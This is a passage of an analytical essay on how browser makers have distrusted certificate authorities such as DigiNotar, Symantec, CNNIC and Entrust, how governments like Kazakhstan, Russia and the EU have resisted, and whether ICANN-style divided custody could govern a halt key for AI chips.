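| July 1 | The intruder reaches the part of the network that contains the CA servers |
| July 10 | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| July 19 | DigiNotar discovers false certificates and revokes 128 |
| July 21 and 27 | DigiNotar revokes 129 more, then another 75 |
| July 28 | DigiNotar finds that computers in Iran have been checking false certificates |
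| August 4 | Use of a false certificate for Google's sites begins to rise quickly |
| August 28 | A Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a Google forum |
| August 29 | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate, and Microsoft removes DigiNotar's roots |
| September 3 | The Dutch government withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
| September 20 | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

DigiNotar had protected its keys with some of the same measures as ICANN. It stored them in an HSM, in a room that employees could enter only with a second employee's approval. *The After-effects of the DigiNotar Crisis* (Jager, 2018) adds that the doors had hand scanners and that activating a key required a smart card and a PIN.

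DigiNotar's CA servers had no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder reached them over the network through other machines inside the company. Prins found that all the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak password gave access to all of them.

An HSM signs whatever an authorized server sends it while a key is active. Some of DigiNotar's servers signed revocation lists automatically, which means their keys were active without anyone inserting a card each time. The intruder could use those keys too. The card for one CA, which served electronic payments in shops, had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout, and without it the intruder couldn't have issued certificates from that CA. ICANN activates its HSMs only during a ceremony, with at least three officers in the room. A CA can't have that protection because its system has to sign all day.

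DigiNotar should have detected the false certificates sooner. A daily check compared issued certificates against the company's records, but Jager reports that it stopped working on July 10, the day of the first false certificate, and wasn't restored until July 19. DigiNotar then hired a security firm, revoked the certificates it knew about and believed by the end of July that it had contained the break-in. According to Jager, it was obliged to tell two Dutch government bodies and its auditor, but didn't. It didn't tell the browser makers either. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists this failure to report the break-in among the main problems in the case.

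The 332 certificates that DigiNotar revoked in July didn't include the one for Google's sites, and DigiNotar's records didn't contain that certificate's serial number. Someone used the certificate to impersonate Google for most of August. The impersonation failed against the forum user because he was using Chrome, which had a built-in list of the CAs allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites. Other browsers would have accepted the certificate. The German government's computer emergency team passed the report to its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar on August 29, almost six weeks after the company had found the first false certificates.

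Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, for names that included Facebook, Skype, the CIA and Israel's Mossad. Logs from DigiNotar's OCSP server recorded requests from 298,140 internet addresses to check the false Google certificate. Prins' interim report placed more than 99 percent of about 300,000 addresses in Iran; the final report gives 95 percent. A sample of the rest consisted mostly of proxies, private networks and exits from the anonymity service Tor, so their users may also have been in Iran. The number of victims is less certain, because people can share an address or use several.

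Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker probably planted false addresses in DNS resolvers, a kind of forgery that DNSSEC can detect. The certificate then made the fake site look genuine. The team traced the intruder to Iran but did not publish a name. The Los Angeles Times reported that a self-described 21-year-old Iranian claimed to have acted alone, while experts suspected the Iranian government.

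### Why selective revocation failed

DigiNotar couldn't cancel only the false certificates because it couldn't find out which ones were false. Its logs were on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted or altered records there, so a lack of suspicious entries didn't prove that nothing had happened.

The OCSP server made this worse by returning "good" for any serial number that DigiNotar hadn't revoked, even one it had no record of. On September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to return "revoked" for any certificate that wasn't on a list of known valid ones.

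Even that might not have been enough. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that DigiNotar's software may have been able to produce a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one but a different public key. An OCSP server looks up only the serial number, so it would have returned "good" for both. DigiNotar could no longer vouch for any certificate from the affected CAs, so the only safe course was to reject them all.

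Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for permanently removing DigiNotar from its list of trusted CAs: DigiNotar hadn't reported the break-in, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and people were using them in real attacks. A few months earlier, another CA, Comodo, had issued nine false certificates to an intruder who left the same signature in both companies' systems. Comodo reported them at once, and Mozilla blocked those certificates but continued to trust Comodo.

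Some readers of Mozilla's announcement thought Comodo deserved the same punishment, and one suggested that large CAs were too big to fail. Another replied that removing a CA that had admitted its mistake would teach others to hide theirs. This argument is persuasive, but it works only if outsiders have another way to catch a CA that stays silent. Comodo's problem was also smaller and better understood, so Mozilla could block the bad certificates one by one.

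Another reader, Ken Dawber, objected that Mozilla had acted as judge, jury and executioner and had harmed innocent website owners. He wanted outsiders to judge the case and a competent CA to run DigiNotar in the meantime. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla answered that a new operator couldn't recall the false certificates, and that leaving DigiNotar in place would endanger far more people than removing it. He added that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Firefox and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser.

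Veditz was right about the danger, but his last point is weaker because a website can't choose which browser its visitors use. DigiNotar's customers had no say in the decision, and their only remedy was to buy a certificate elsewhere.

### The Dutch government asks for time

In Firefox's first update, Mozilla stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates except those issued under PKIoverheid, which it left working at the Dutch government's request. Those certificates led to a root that belonged to the Dutch state, and the government's computer emergency team said that the break-in hadn't affected them.

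The exception named only one of the state's two roots, so Firefox immediately blocked some government sites that it should have accepted. The bug report *Remove the exemptions for the Staat der Nederlanden root*, by the Mozilla developer gerv, lists municipal websites in Eindhoven and Valkenswaard among those affected and gives an estimate of about 24 hours for another update. Developers wrote a correction, but it was soon no longer needed. Fox-IT found that the intruder had also reached the server that issued PKIoverheid certificates, and the government withdrew its assurance. Mozilla then removed the exception.

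Mozilla had relied on the word of a government that depended on the certificates and hadn't yet seen the evidence. It corrected the mistake within days, but users of those sites were unprotected until then.

The government announced its change of mind at a press conference in the middle of the night (van der Meulen 2013, *DigiNotar*). On September 3, DigiNotar's board gave control of the company's operations to a director acting for the state. The board's consent was useful because the government's legal powers were unclear. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* criticizes the lack of a legal foundation for essential steps in the affair.

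The Dutch state took over DigiNotar, whose certificates it no longer trusted, because many government systems still needed them. Citing the Dutch Safety Board, Jager writes that revoking the certificates immediately would have seriously disrupted online government services and stopped tax payments. Officials needed time to install certificates from other CAs.

On September 5, Microsoft announced an update that would block all of DigiNotar's CAs worldwide, but it delayed the update in the Netherlands for a week at the Dutch government's request. Dutch users who wanted the protection sooner could install it by hand. According to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, some organizations deliberately held back the update for more than a week.

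DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011) relays a newspaper report that most Dutch government sites had come close to a blackout. The justice minister told the public that pen, paper and fax were the only secure ways to communicate with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times. Fox News' *Massive Hack Attack Forces Dutch Return to Paper and Pencil* (2015) reports that lawyers lost access to the bar association's internal network and that courts told them to use fax and mail. Yet the letter to parliament mentions problems with online services at only a few municipalities when Microsoft's update arrived. Extensive emergency work helped limit the disruption. The crisis occupied many public and private organizations for almost two weeks, according to the justice inspectorate, Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie.

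DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on September 19, three weeks after Microsoft removed its roots. Its government certificates and those for legal signatures were not revoked until September 28, and most of the others not until November 1. The tax administration kept using some after that, having taken extra security measures and accepted the remaining risk.

### A public record of every certificate

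Nobody outside DigiNotar noticed the false Google certificate for seven weeks, and it was caught only because Chrome made a special check for Google's sites. Google engineers responded with certificate transparency, a system of public logs, and published a specification for it through the IETF in 2013.

Before issuing a certificate, a CA sends a nearly finished version to several logs. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log, normally within a day. The website presents these timestamps with its certificate, and the browser refuses a certificate that lacks them. Chrome has required them for all certificates issued since the end of April 2018.

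The log's operator can add entries but can't secretly change or delete them, because the entries form a tree of hashes. Suppose a log contains four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each one, combines the hashes of A and B into a new hash, does the same for C and D, and combines those two results into a top hash, which it signs and publishes. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone who has C can recompute the top hash and compare it with the published one. If the operator had altered or removed C, the two wouldn't match.

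The proof stays short as the log grows, because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash. In a log of a billion certificates, a proof needs about 30 hashes. An operator could still try to show different logs to different people, so observers compare the top hashes they receive.

Most of today's browsers would reject a false certificate from DigiNotar's intruder unless it appeared in these logs. If it did, Google could see it within about a day, and the intruder couldn't erase the entry, because the logs are on other organizations' computers.

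Logging exposes a false certificate only if someone reads the logs, and it doesn't prevent a CA from issuing one. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare learned that a Croatian CA, Fina, had issued a dozen certificates for Cloudflare's public DNS resolver without permission, some more than a year earlier. The certificates had been in the logs all along, but Cloudflare's monitoring had missed them.

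### Symantec's unsupervised partners

In September 2011, just after DigiNotar's collapse, a Symantec manager assured the Los Angeles Times that "not all certificate authorities are created equal". Symantec had bought several of the web's oldest CAs, including Thawte and the certificate business of Verisign, the company that still operates the root zone. These CAs were especially valuable because even very old devices accepted their certificates.

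In September 2015, Google's engineers checked the transparency logs and found a certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. Symantec's subsidiary Thawte had issued it. Symantec said employees had made the certificate during an internal test and that it had never left the company's control. It dismissed the employees and reported 23 improper test certificates, but Google's engineers quickly found more in the logs. After a further search, Symantec reported another 164 certificates for real domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google continued to trust Symantec but required it to log every certificate it issued from June 1, 2016.

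The next complaint came from Andrew Ayer, a security researcher outside Google. On January 19, 2017, he posted a list of suspicious Symantec certificates he had found in the logs to Mozilla's public forum on CA policy. Google investigated for two months, then published its findings and a proposed penalty. Markham, who was handling the case for Mozilla, reprinted the proposal in a message to the same forum titled *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (2017).

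Google found that Symantec had let at least four outside organizations cause certificates to be issued and had not supervised those organizations properly. When Symantec received evidence that they weren't meeting the required standards, it didn't promptly disclose the problem. The count of improper certificates grew from 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years.

Symantec called Google's claims exaggerated and misleading, saying that 127 certificates were faulty and that no consumer had been harmed. Apparently, Symantec counted only the certificates it accepted were faulty, while Google counted all those that depended on checks by partners Google no longer considered reliable. Symantec's number is better evidence of actual mistakes, but Google's also matters to a browser maker because it shows how many certificates relied on checks that nobody could vouch for.

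Google thought an immediate ban would be too disruptive. In January 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30 percent of valid certificates, though its share had since fallen. Firefox data suggested that Symantec's certificates made up 42 percent of those that browsers checked, but Google thought a few busy sites had inflated that figure. A sudden ban would have triggered warnings on many sites, and Google feared that people would learn to ignore them.

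Google proposed instead to lower the maximum lifetime of Symantec's certificates in steps, from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine months in Chrome 64. Owners of longer-lived certificates would have to replace them after Symantec had rechecked their details. New certificates could last no more than nine months, so if Symantec failed again, all the sites using them could move to other CAs within that time. It also wanted to stop displaying the company names in Symantec's premium certificates for at least a year.

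### Four months of bargaining

Google invited comments from website owners, other browser makers and Symantec itself. The plan changed considerably before Google settled it on July 27, 2017. The maximum lifetimes disappeared, and the date of issue took their place:

- By December 1, 2017, an independent company would issue Symantec's certificates from its own systems.
- Around April 17, 2018, Chrome 66 would reject certificates that Symantec had issued before June 1, 2016.
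- Around October 23, 2018, Chrome 70 would reject everything from Symantec's old systems, whatever its date.

The older certificates went first because Symantec hadn't been required to log them all, so nobody outside the company knew exactly what they included.

Google had originally suggested August 2017 for this first step, and Mozilla had suggested December. Google concluded that October would give website owners too little notice and that the next few versions of Chrome fell too close to the holidays, when many companies avoid changing their systems. Alex Gaynor, a participant in Mozilla's forum, objected that companies had four months to install a certificate before December and that CAs shouldn't benefit from dragging out the process.

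Mozilla had to decide whether Firefox should withdraw trust before Chrome did. J.C. Jones argued that doing so would improve the web's security little while Chrome's many users remained exposed, and that Mozilla would spend months explaining why some sites worked in Chrome but not in Firefox. Vincent Lynch, who disclosed that his employer sold Symantec certificates, also preferred a single date because it would be easier to communicate. Mozilla accepted Google's date, as Markham had said it would by default.

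Mozilla had some influence through its forum, where Ayer made the problem public and anyone could question Symantec and the browser makers. Google observed that Microsoft and Apple, by contrast, didn't give advance notice of decisions to withdraw trust. But Mozilla's influence was limited. Once Chrome, the browser with the most users, had set a date, Mozilla had little to gain from a different one.

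Many other programs copy Mozilla's list of roots, so the list also affected developers who had no part in the debate. Symantec wanted its old roots to stay on the list after browsers stopped accepting them. Markham refused to make an exception and said the list would continue to reflect Mozilla's own decisions.

Symantec chose DigiCert, another CA, to issue the replacement certificates. It then decided to sell DigiCert its entire certificate business instead of rebuilding it, according to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Customers could stay with the brand they knew or switch to any other CA. Website owners who replaced a certificate through Symantec's old systems in the autumn of 2017 had to replace it again before October 2018.

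Chrome would continue to accept a few intermediate CAs that used Symantec's roots but had independent operators and audits, including CAs run by Apple and by Google itself. This exception was reasonable, since Symantec's failures hadn't affected them, but Google was judging a company that was its supplier and that it had competed with since starting its own root CA that January. Google also let businesses set Chrome on their own computers to accept Symantec's old certificates until January 2019, which gave them time to fix internal systems without exposing the public.

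In October 2018 Mozilla postponed the final step in withdrawing trust from Symantec by one version of Firefox, because more than 1 percent of the million most popular websites still used certificates that Firefox was about to reject. The websites had been given more than a year's notice.

### Fast for the small CA, slow for the large one

| | DigiNotar | Symantec |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A break-in, and false certificates in use against real people | Repeated failures of supervision, with no public evidence of an attack |
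| Market share | Small, but important to the Dutch government | More than 30 percent of valid certificates in January 2015 |
| From public evidence to full distrust | About a week, or two in the Netherlands | 21 months |
| Substitutes | Other CAs, though some government systems needed weeks to switch | Other CAs, or DigiCert's replacement under the same brands |
| Harm to bystanders | Emergency work and a partial return to paper | Early replacement of certificates, sometimes twice |

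The browser makers had good reason to move faster against DigiNotar, because people in Iran were already in danger. But Symantec's size also protected it. Google cited the risk of disruption when it rejected an immediate ban, and a smaller CA with the same record would probably have had less time. Two cases aren't enough to tell how much of the delay came from weaker evidence and how much from market share.

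In the debate over Symantec, David Ross pointed out that browsers had dropped DigiNotar abruptly without causing a catastrophe. Jakob Bohm replied that dropping DigiNotar was much less risky because it was a national CA. Bohm's argument is stronger, because the Netherlands, where people depended on DigiNotar, shows the effects of losing a CA better than the rest of the world does. The Dutch government asked two browser makers for special treatment within a week.

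Most websites could easily switch to a competing CA because their visitors' browsers accepted the new certificate without any change. But the Dutch government needed weeks to replace certificates in systems that exchanged data automatically.

### Distrust from a set date

In 2011 a reader of Mozilla's announcement suggested rejecting only the certificates that a CA had issued within a certain period. Bob Relyea, who was working on the code, replied that developers were considering something similar. Firefox already treated DigiNotar's certificates differently depending on whether they were dated before or after July 1, 2011. But a CA sets the dates on the certificates it issues, and Veditz warned that an intruder who had obtained a certificate that could sign others could forge the date.

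Certificate transparency largely solved the problem of backdating. A log's operator timestamps each certificate submitted to it, so a dishonest CA can't backdate a certificate without that operator's help. A browser can now accept a CA's old certificates and reject its new ones.

Chrome used this method against Entrust, a large and long-established CA, in 2024. Google said Entrust had broken industry rules for years and hadn't kept its promises to improve. That spring, for example, Entrust had resisted revoking thousands of certificates that didn't meet the required format. Only a CA can revoke its own certificates, but browser makers can distrust a CA that fails to do so. Chrome acted even though nobody had broken into Entrust and there was no sign that it had issued certificates to impostors.

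In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates first logged after October 31, a cutoff it later moved to November 11. Mozilla chose November 30. Certificates from before the cutoff worked until they expired. Since a website certificate could last at most 398 days, the last of them ran out in December 2025. Website owners could switch to another CA at their normal renewal. Entrust kept some customers by selling certificates that another CA issued, and in 2025 it sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

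Google took the same approach in May 2025 to Chunghwa Telecom, whose largest shareholder is Taiwan's government, and to Netlock, a Hungarian CA. It again cited a pattern of compliance failures and unkept promises. Chrome rejects certificates from either CA that were first logged after July 31, 2025, while older ones could remain valid until as late as early September 2026. As with Symantec, a business can override the decision on its own computers, in this case by installing the CA's root.

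Distrusting only certificates issued after a cutoff date disrupts websites and their users much less than the treatment of DigiNotar or Symantec did, because no working certificate suddenly fails. However, users remain exposed to any undiscovered bad certificates issued before the cutoff. That exposure is getting shorter because the industry is shortening certificates' lives. Since March 2026 a new website certificate has lasted at most 200 days, and the limit will drop to 100 days in 2027 and 47 in 2029. By then, a CA's old certificates will expire within seven weeks of a cutoff.

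A cutoff date suits a CA that has been careless but whose existing certificates are probably genuine. It wouldn't have helped with DigiNotar, where the attacker's certificates were already in use. After a similar break-in, browser makers would still have to reject the CA's old certificates along with the new ones, and legitimate websites would again have only days to replace theirs.

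## When governments resist browser distrust

DigiNotar and Symantec had to accept the browser makers' decisions because their customers needed websites that worked in Chrome and Firefox. A government can instead tell its citizens to install a certificate by hand, promote a browser that accepts it, or legally require browsers to accept it. China, Kazakhstan, Russia and the European Union have responded in very different ways to foreign control over which certificates browsers accept.

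### A Chinese authority loses its place

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) manages the .cn domain, and in early 2015 it also ran a CA that all major browsers accepted. Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015) describes CNNIC as a nonprofit administered by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the government's internet regulator.

That March, CNNIC gave a 23-day intermediate certificate for testing to Mideast Communication Systems (MCS), an Egyptian company. The certificate had no technical limits, so MCS could use it to issue certificates for any website, although the contract allowed this only for MCS's own domains. MCS put the private key in a firewall that inspects encrypted traffic by impersonating the sites people visit. When someone on MCS's network opened a Google site, the firewall automatically created a false certificate for that site.

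Google discovered the false certificates on March 20 and blocked the intermediate certificate. The harm was probably small. Langley (2015) reports in *Maintaining digital certificate security* that neither Google nor CNNIC believed anyone had used the false certificates outside MCS's test network. Mozilla was more concerned about CNNIC's conduct. CNNIC's published rules didn't cover issuing an intermediate certificate to an outsider, and it hadn't checked how MCS would store the key. Less than a year earlier, it had assured Mozilla that all its intermediate certificates were either technically limited or publicly disclosed. Mozilla thought an audit could easily have missed this one, because auditors had to sample only 3 percent of a CA's certificates.

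On April 1, Google announced that Chrome would drop CNNIC's roots but accept its existing certificates for a limited time, using a published list. Mozilla decided to reject any CNNIC certificate dated April 1 or later. It also asked CNNIC for a list of its valid certificates and planned to publish the list so that anyone could spot a backdated certificate (Mozilla, *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates*, 2015). Both companies invited CNNIC to reapply.

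CNNIC's *Declaration* (2015) called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible" and promised existing customers that it wouldn't affect their rights, but didn't discuss what had happened at MCS. GreatFire, a group that campaigns against Chinese censorship, reported in *CNNIC censored Google and Mozilla’s posts about CNNIC CA* that Chinese translations of Google's and Mozilla's posts disappeared from the internet in China. A blogger who had translated Google's post said officials had phoned him to demand its removal. None of this restored browsers' trust in CNNIC, and Mozilla later removed CNNIC's roots from its list.

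Richard Wang of WoSign, another Chinese CA, complained to an industry mailing list that browsers had kept the roots of Comodo and the Turkish CA TurkTrust, although both had also issued false certificates for Google (Wang, 2015). Mozilla's own comparison of earlier cases gives his complaint of unequal treatment some support. In 2012 the American company Trustwave admitted that it had knowingly issued certificates for intercepting traffic, and Mozilla took no specific action against it. In 2013 part of the French government used an intermediate certificate from the government's own CA to intercept traffic. Mozilla restricted that CA to .fr and the 12 domains of French overseas territories.

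A Google engineer referred Wang to Mozilla's document, which had already explained that CNNIC deliberately gave the certificate to an outsider, against its own rules. CNNIC had also acknowledged Mozilla's warnings about interception several times. Those warnings are a good reason to treat CNNIC more harshly than Trustwave, whose case had led to the first of them. They are a less convincing reason to treat it more harshly than France, although the French certificate had stayed within one organization. Restricting CNNIC to .cn would also have protected Google's sites, and the document doesn't explain why Mozilla rejected that option.

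### Kazakhstan asks citizens to install a certificate

Kazakhstan wanted to read encrypted traffic. An internet provider can do this by placing itself between a user and a website and presenting its own certificate for the site, signed with a government key. A browser that doesn't accept the government's root certificate shows a warning. If the user has installed that root, the browser normally accepts the connection and the provider can read everything, including passwords.

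Kazakhstan's government first tried to get its root certificate into browsers through the usual application process. Mozilla (2019) says it turned down the application in 2015 after learning that the government planned to intercept traffic. The government's other attempts relied on users to install the certificate themselves.

| Period | What the authorities did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | Passed a law requiring telecom companies to use a "national security certificate" | The companies announced a start in January 2016, but the plan lapsed |
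| July 2019 | Had phone companies tell customers to install a root called Qaznet, and intercepted traffic to at least 37 domains | The president ended the program on August 6, and browser makers blocked the root on August 21 |
| December 2020 | Told people to install a new root during a cybersecurity exercise | Mozilla, Apple, Google and Microsoft blocked it |
| 2021 to 2024 | Intercepted traffic to at least 14 domains using further roots | Mozilla blocked those too |

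Officials said the certificate would make people safer. The prosecutor general said in a statement that it protected them from terrorist propaganda, pornography and hacking, and that anyone who intercepted data illegally could face up to five years in prison (Kazpravda, *Любые правонарушения будут пресекаться*). In 2020 a representative of the State Technical Service was more direct, saying that 70 percent of the country's traffic was encrypted and that officials couldn't find prohibited content in it without interception (Kabyshev, Daiyrbekov and colleagues, 2024, *Kazakhstan*).

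The choice of sites makes the official explanation hard to fully accept. RFE/RL's *Kazakh Authorities Begin Spying On User Web Traffic* cites University of Michigan researchers who found that the 2019 interception targeted Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, email and messaging. They concluded that its purpose was to monitor users of those services.

When browser makers blocked Kazakhstan's root, they went further than dropping a CA from their lists, because they overrode a choice that users had made on their own devices. A browser normally accepts any root that the device's owner installs, even one the browser maker doesn't trust. Google's *Protecting Chrome users in Kazakhstan* (2019) explains that developers need this option for testing and companies use it to monitor their own networks, but that it isn't appropriate for intercepting traffic on the public internet. Overriding users' choice was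 justified because many of them hadn't made it freely. People who refused to install the root in 2019 reported trouble reaching social networks and messaging services.

President Tokayev called off the 2019 program two weeks before the block, describing it as a successful test. Dmitry Doroshenko, a telecommunications expert, told Global Voices, an international network of bloggers and journalists, that concern about the security of online payments had played a major role in the decision. Banks and technology companies didn't want customers to blame them for leaked data. The browser makers' block prevented the government from using the same root again, as the EFF, an American digital rights group, pointed out at the time.

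Since then, the government has created new roots and Mozilla has blocked them. Wilson's *Add another regenerated version of the Kazakhstan MITM root to OneCRL* records one replacement with the same purpose but a different key. A government can create a root in minutes, but a browser maker has to learn about the root before sending out an update to block it. Kabyshev and colleagues found signs of interception on at least 19 networks between 2021 and 2024. Firefox had blocked all the roots involved by the time of their report, so its users would see an error instead of unknowingly sending their passwords to the government. But they still couldn't reach the site, and the government could also block it without any certificate.

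The person who reported one of the roots to Mozilla, theuser, wrote in *Add New Kazakhstan Root Certificate to OneCRL* that many people install them anyway to reach certain government websites. The EFF warned in 2019 that Kazakhstan's government might push people toward a browser without the block. Daniil Vartanov, an IT expert from Kyrgyzstan, doubted that Kazakhstan could build a separate internet like China's, because its market was too small to support its own versions of Facebook or Twitter. Russia has a larger market and its own popular browser.

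### Russia builds its own system

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, sanctions led foreign CAs to stop serving some Russian banks and other organizations. Russia's digital ministry responded by setting up a national CA within weeks. Two Russian browsers, Yandex Browser and Atom, accept its certificates, but Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge don't include its root. The foreign CAs had withdrawn service before any browser maker had to decide whether to trust a Russian authority.

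A much larger wave of revocations began in the summer of 2026. TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* reported in August that the Japanese CA GlobalSign had revoked certificates because of sanctions. By late November, foreign CAs had revoked almost 11,000 certificates belonging to Russian companies, according to Kommersant's *Агенты безопасности соединений* (2026). The newspaper also obtained a breakdown of 220 revocations for Russian companies' sites under neighboring countries' domains. In 142 cases the stated reason was "privilege withdrawn", which an official at a Russian domain registrar linked to sanctions. The stated reason was never a stolen or compromised key.

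The Belarusian subsidiary of Sber, Russia's largest bank, could not easily find a replacement. On November 20 the Italian CA Actalis revoked certificates for almost twenty of its domains. Kommersant found that another of the bank's certificates, issued by the South Korean CA NAVER and valid from the same day, had also been revoked. DigiNotar's customers could buy certificates from a competitor because the browser makers objected only to DigiNotar. Competition among CAs helps a customer much less when many of them refuse to serve it. Still, the number of revocations doesn't show how many sites failed, because some companies had already installed other certificates.

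In July 2026 the digital ministry asked Russians to install the national certificates on their phones and computers. Vechernyaya Kazan's *Минцифры советует установить российские сертификаты безопасности на гаджеты* (2026) reports the ministry's warning that banks, shops and other familiar sites might otherwise stop opening in foreign browsers. The advice works only if those browsers accept the Russian root when a user installs it, unlike the Kazakh roots they have blocked. Treating the Russian root differently is reasonable if Russia uses it only to identify Russian sites, and there seems to be no public evidence that Russia has used it for mass interception.

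The ministry could use the same root that certifies a Russian bank's website to certify a fake version of Gmail. Yandex said in 2022 that its browser would accept national certificates only for a published list of sites. Someone who installs the root in Chrome doesn't get that protection, and Chrome doesn't require certificates from a user-installed root to appear in the public transparency logs. Those users therefore have to trust the ministry not to misuse the root, and outsiders would have more trouble finding out if it did.

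Russia has kept its banks and government sites working at home without permission from foreign companies. The system is less useful abroad, because a Russian bank's customer in Belarus or Kazakhstan also needs a browser that accepts the Russian root, and would have to let a foreign government's CA vouch for any site they visit.

### Europe writes recognition into law

The European Union has tried to limit browser makers' discretion by law. Its revised regulation on electronic identification, eIDAS, took effect in May 2024. Article 45 concerns qualified certificates for website authentication, or QWACs, which identify the person or company behind a website. A national supervisory body must approve the companies that issue QWACs, and it adds those companies to an official list.

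Under Article 45, browser makers must recognize QWACs, support them and display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way. Small companies are exempt during their first five years of offering a browser. The article also bars mandatory requirements for QWACs beyond those in the regulation.

Article 45a restricts what browser makers can do when they lose confidence in a certificate. They may take precautionary measures only if they have "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or the loss of integrity of an identified certificate or set of certificates. They must promptly explain their measures in writing to the European Commission, the supervisory body, the issuer and the certificate's owner. The supervisory body then investigates. If it doesn't withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

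This procedure would probably have let browsers act quickly against DigiNotar, because they could block its certificates first and explain afterward. It suits the Entrust case less well, because Google could cite only a record of broken rules and promises. Under Article 45a, an issuer could argue that a poor record isn't a breach, and the supervisory body that had approved the issuer would assess the browser's complaint.

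In November 2023, several hundred security researchers objected to the nearly final text in an open letter. They warned that a government could approve a CA and use its certificates to intercept traffic anywhere in the EU, and that browser makers couldn't remove the CA without that government's agreement. A single careless or dishonest national authority could endanger people in all 27 countries. The researchers also feared that the ban on extra requirements would stop browser makers from requiring safeguards such as certificate transparency.

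The Commission answered that browsers had to recognize QWACs only to display who owned a site. It read the law as leaving browser makers free to keep their own security policies and to decide how browsers set up encrypted connections and check the keys they use. The regulation's preamble contains similar language. If courts accept this reading, it answers the researchers' main fear. However, a preamble can only help judges interpret a law's articles, not override them, and Article 45 doesn't clearly separate displaying an owner's identity from securing the connection.

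A technical standard from ETSI, a European standards body, offers a way to make that separation. It describes two methods:

- With one certificate, the QWAC both identifies the owner and secures the connection.
- With two certificates, an ordinary certificate from a CA that the browser accepts secures the connection. A separate QWAC identifies the owner, who uses its key to sign a hash of the ordinary certificate. That signature ties the two certificates together.

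If browsers use QWACs only in the second way, a dishonest issuer could make a browser display a false company name but couldn't use the QWAC to decrypt anyone's traffic. The Commission was supposed to name the technical standards by May 21, 2025, but appears to have done so only that December. By then, Chrome and Firefox developers had begun writing code for the two-certificate method, so the main question in 2026 was how browsers would recognize QWACs in practice. No court seems to have settled how far their duty to recognize them extends.

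Chrome's treatment of Netlock somewhat supports the Commission's narrow reading. Netlock is a qualified provider under EU law, yet Google stopped accepting its new website certificates in the summer of 2025, more than a year after the regulation took effect. However, Google was applying its rules for ordinary certificates. A refusal to recognize a QWAC as proof of identity would test the law more directly.

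### A private power over a public function

A few companies, most of them American, control whether browsers accept the certificates that other countries' banks, courts and tax offices need. Mozilla's policy lets it remove a certificate "at any time and for any reason". Mozilla discusses many cases in public, but a CA that disagrees has no independent body to appeal to. Google also runs a CA, so it makes rules for its own competitors. If the US government ordered American companies to distrust a foreign CA, the order could apply to Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla at once.

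This lack of a mandate matters even when the decisions are correct. CNNIC had broken its own rules, but users and officials in China had no vote on its penalty. A state asked to accept a foreign halt key could raise the same objection.

The best argument for the browser makers' power is that the people a failed CA harms may live outside the country that supervises it. DigiNotar's false Google certificate mostly exposed people in Iran, but Dutch authorities supervised the company. Browser makers could protect users in both countries with one update. They could also protect people in Kazakhstan from their own government, which no Kazakh regulator was likely to do. The Committee to Protect Journalists' statement *Google, Mozilla revoke authority of CNNIC after breach of trust* (2015) welcomed the action against CNNIC because lapses like CNNIC's put journalists at greater risk.

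Government supervisors have a clearer mandate than browser makers, but they don't necessarily judge better. The Dutch government vouched for its DigiNotar certificates and had to withdraw that assurance within days. Under the EU's system, a supervisor would investigate an issuer it had approved, on behalf of people in other countries who had no part in choosing the supervisor. The supervisor's independence from the issuer and from its own government would matter as much as its legal authority.

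Browser makers also disagree about whether to trust government CAs. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) found that Microsoft trusted many government organizations that others didn't. The paper calls government certificates in browsers' lists "dangerous, and hardly justifiable" and argues that a government should buy certificates from an accepted CA like anyone else. That advice made more sense before 2026. A bank or ministry that foreign CAs refuse to serve legitimately needs a domestic one.

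A government may need a domestic CA to keep its own sites online during a dispute with foreign companies, but that doesn't entitle the CA to vouch for the whole web. Mozilla's restriction on the French government's CA shows a possible compromise, in which browsers accept a national CA only for the country's own domains. The government could then keep its tax office online but couldn't use the CA to impersonate Google. It could still intercept traffic to sites under its own domain, so people there would need transparency logs outside its control to detect this.

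## Would divided custody work for a halt key?

Several authors have suggested that governments could share control of AI chips, but none appears to have worked out how many key holders would have to agree or what would happen if some refused.

The simplest schemes rely on one authority. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a national regulator or treaty body would issue expiring licenses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes barring countries without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips, with security features on the chips as a later step. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition of countries would locate AI chips, monitor their use, and develop on-chip controls so that it could allow more safe uses with fewer inspections.

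Other proposals come closer to divided custody. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a quorum of states could set the chips' rules, and that chips could require several states' approval before a large training run. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, lists three possible holders for a license signing key: a regulator, an escrow agent who keeps the key on others' behalf, or a group of stakeholder representatives, a minimum number of whom must act together. The paper treats this choice as a basic assumption about trust, because whoever holds the key is the governing authority.

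Whether ICANN's arrangement would suit such a key is a matter for inference from ICANN's rules and some arithmetic.

### The case for copying ICANN

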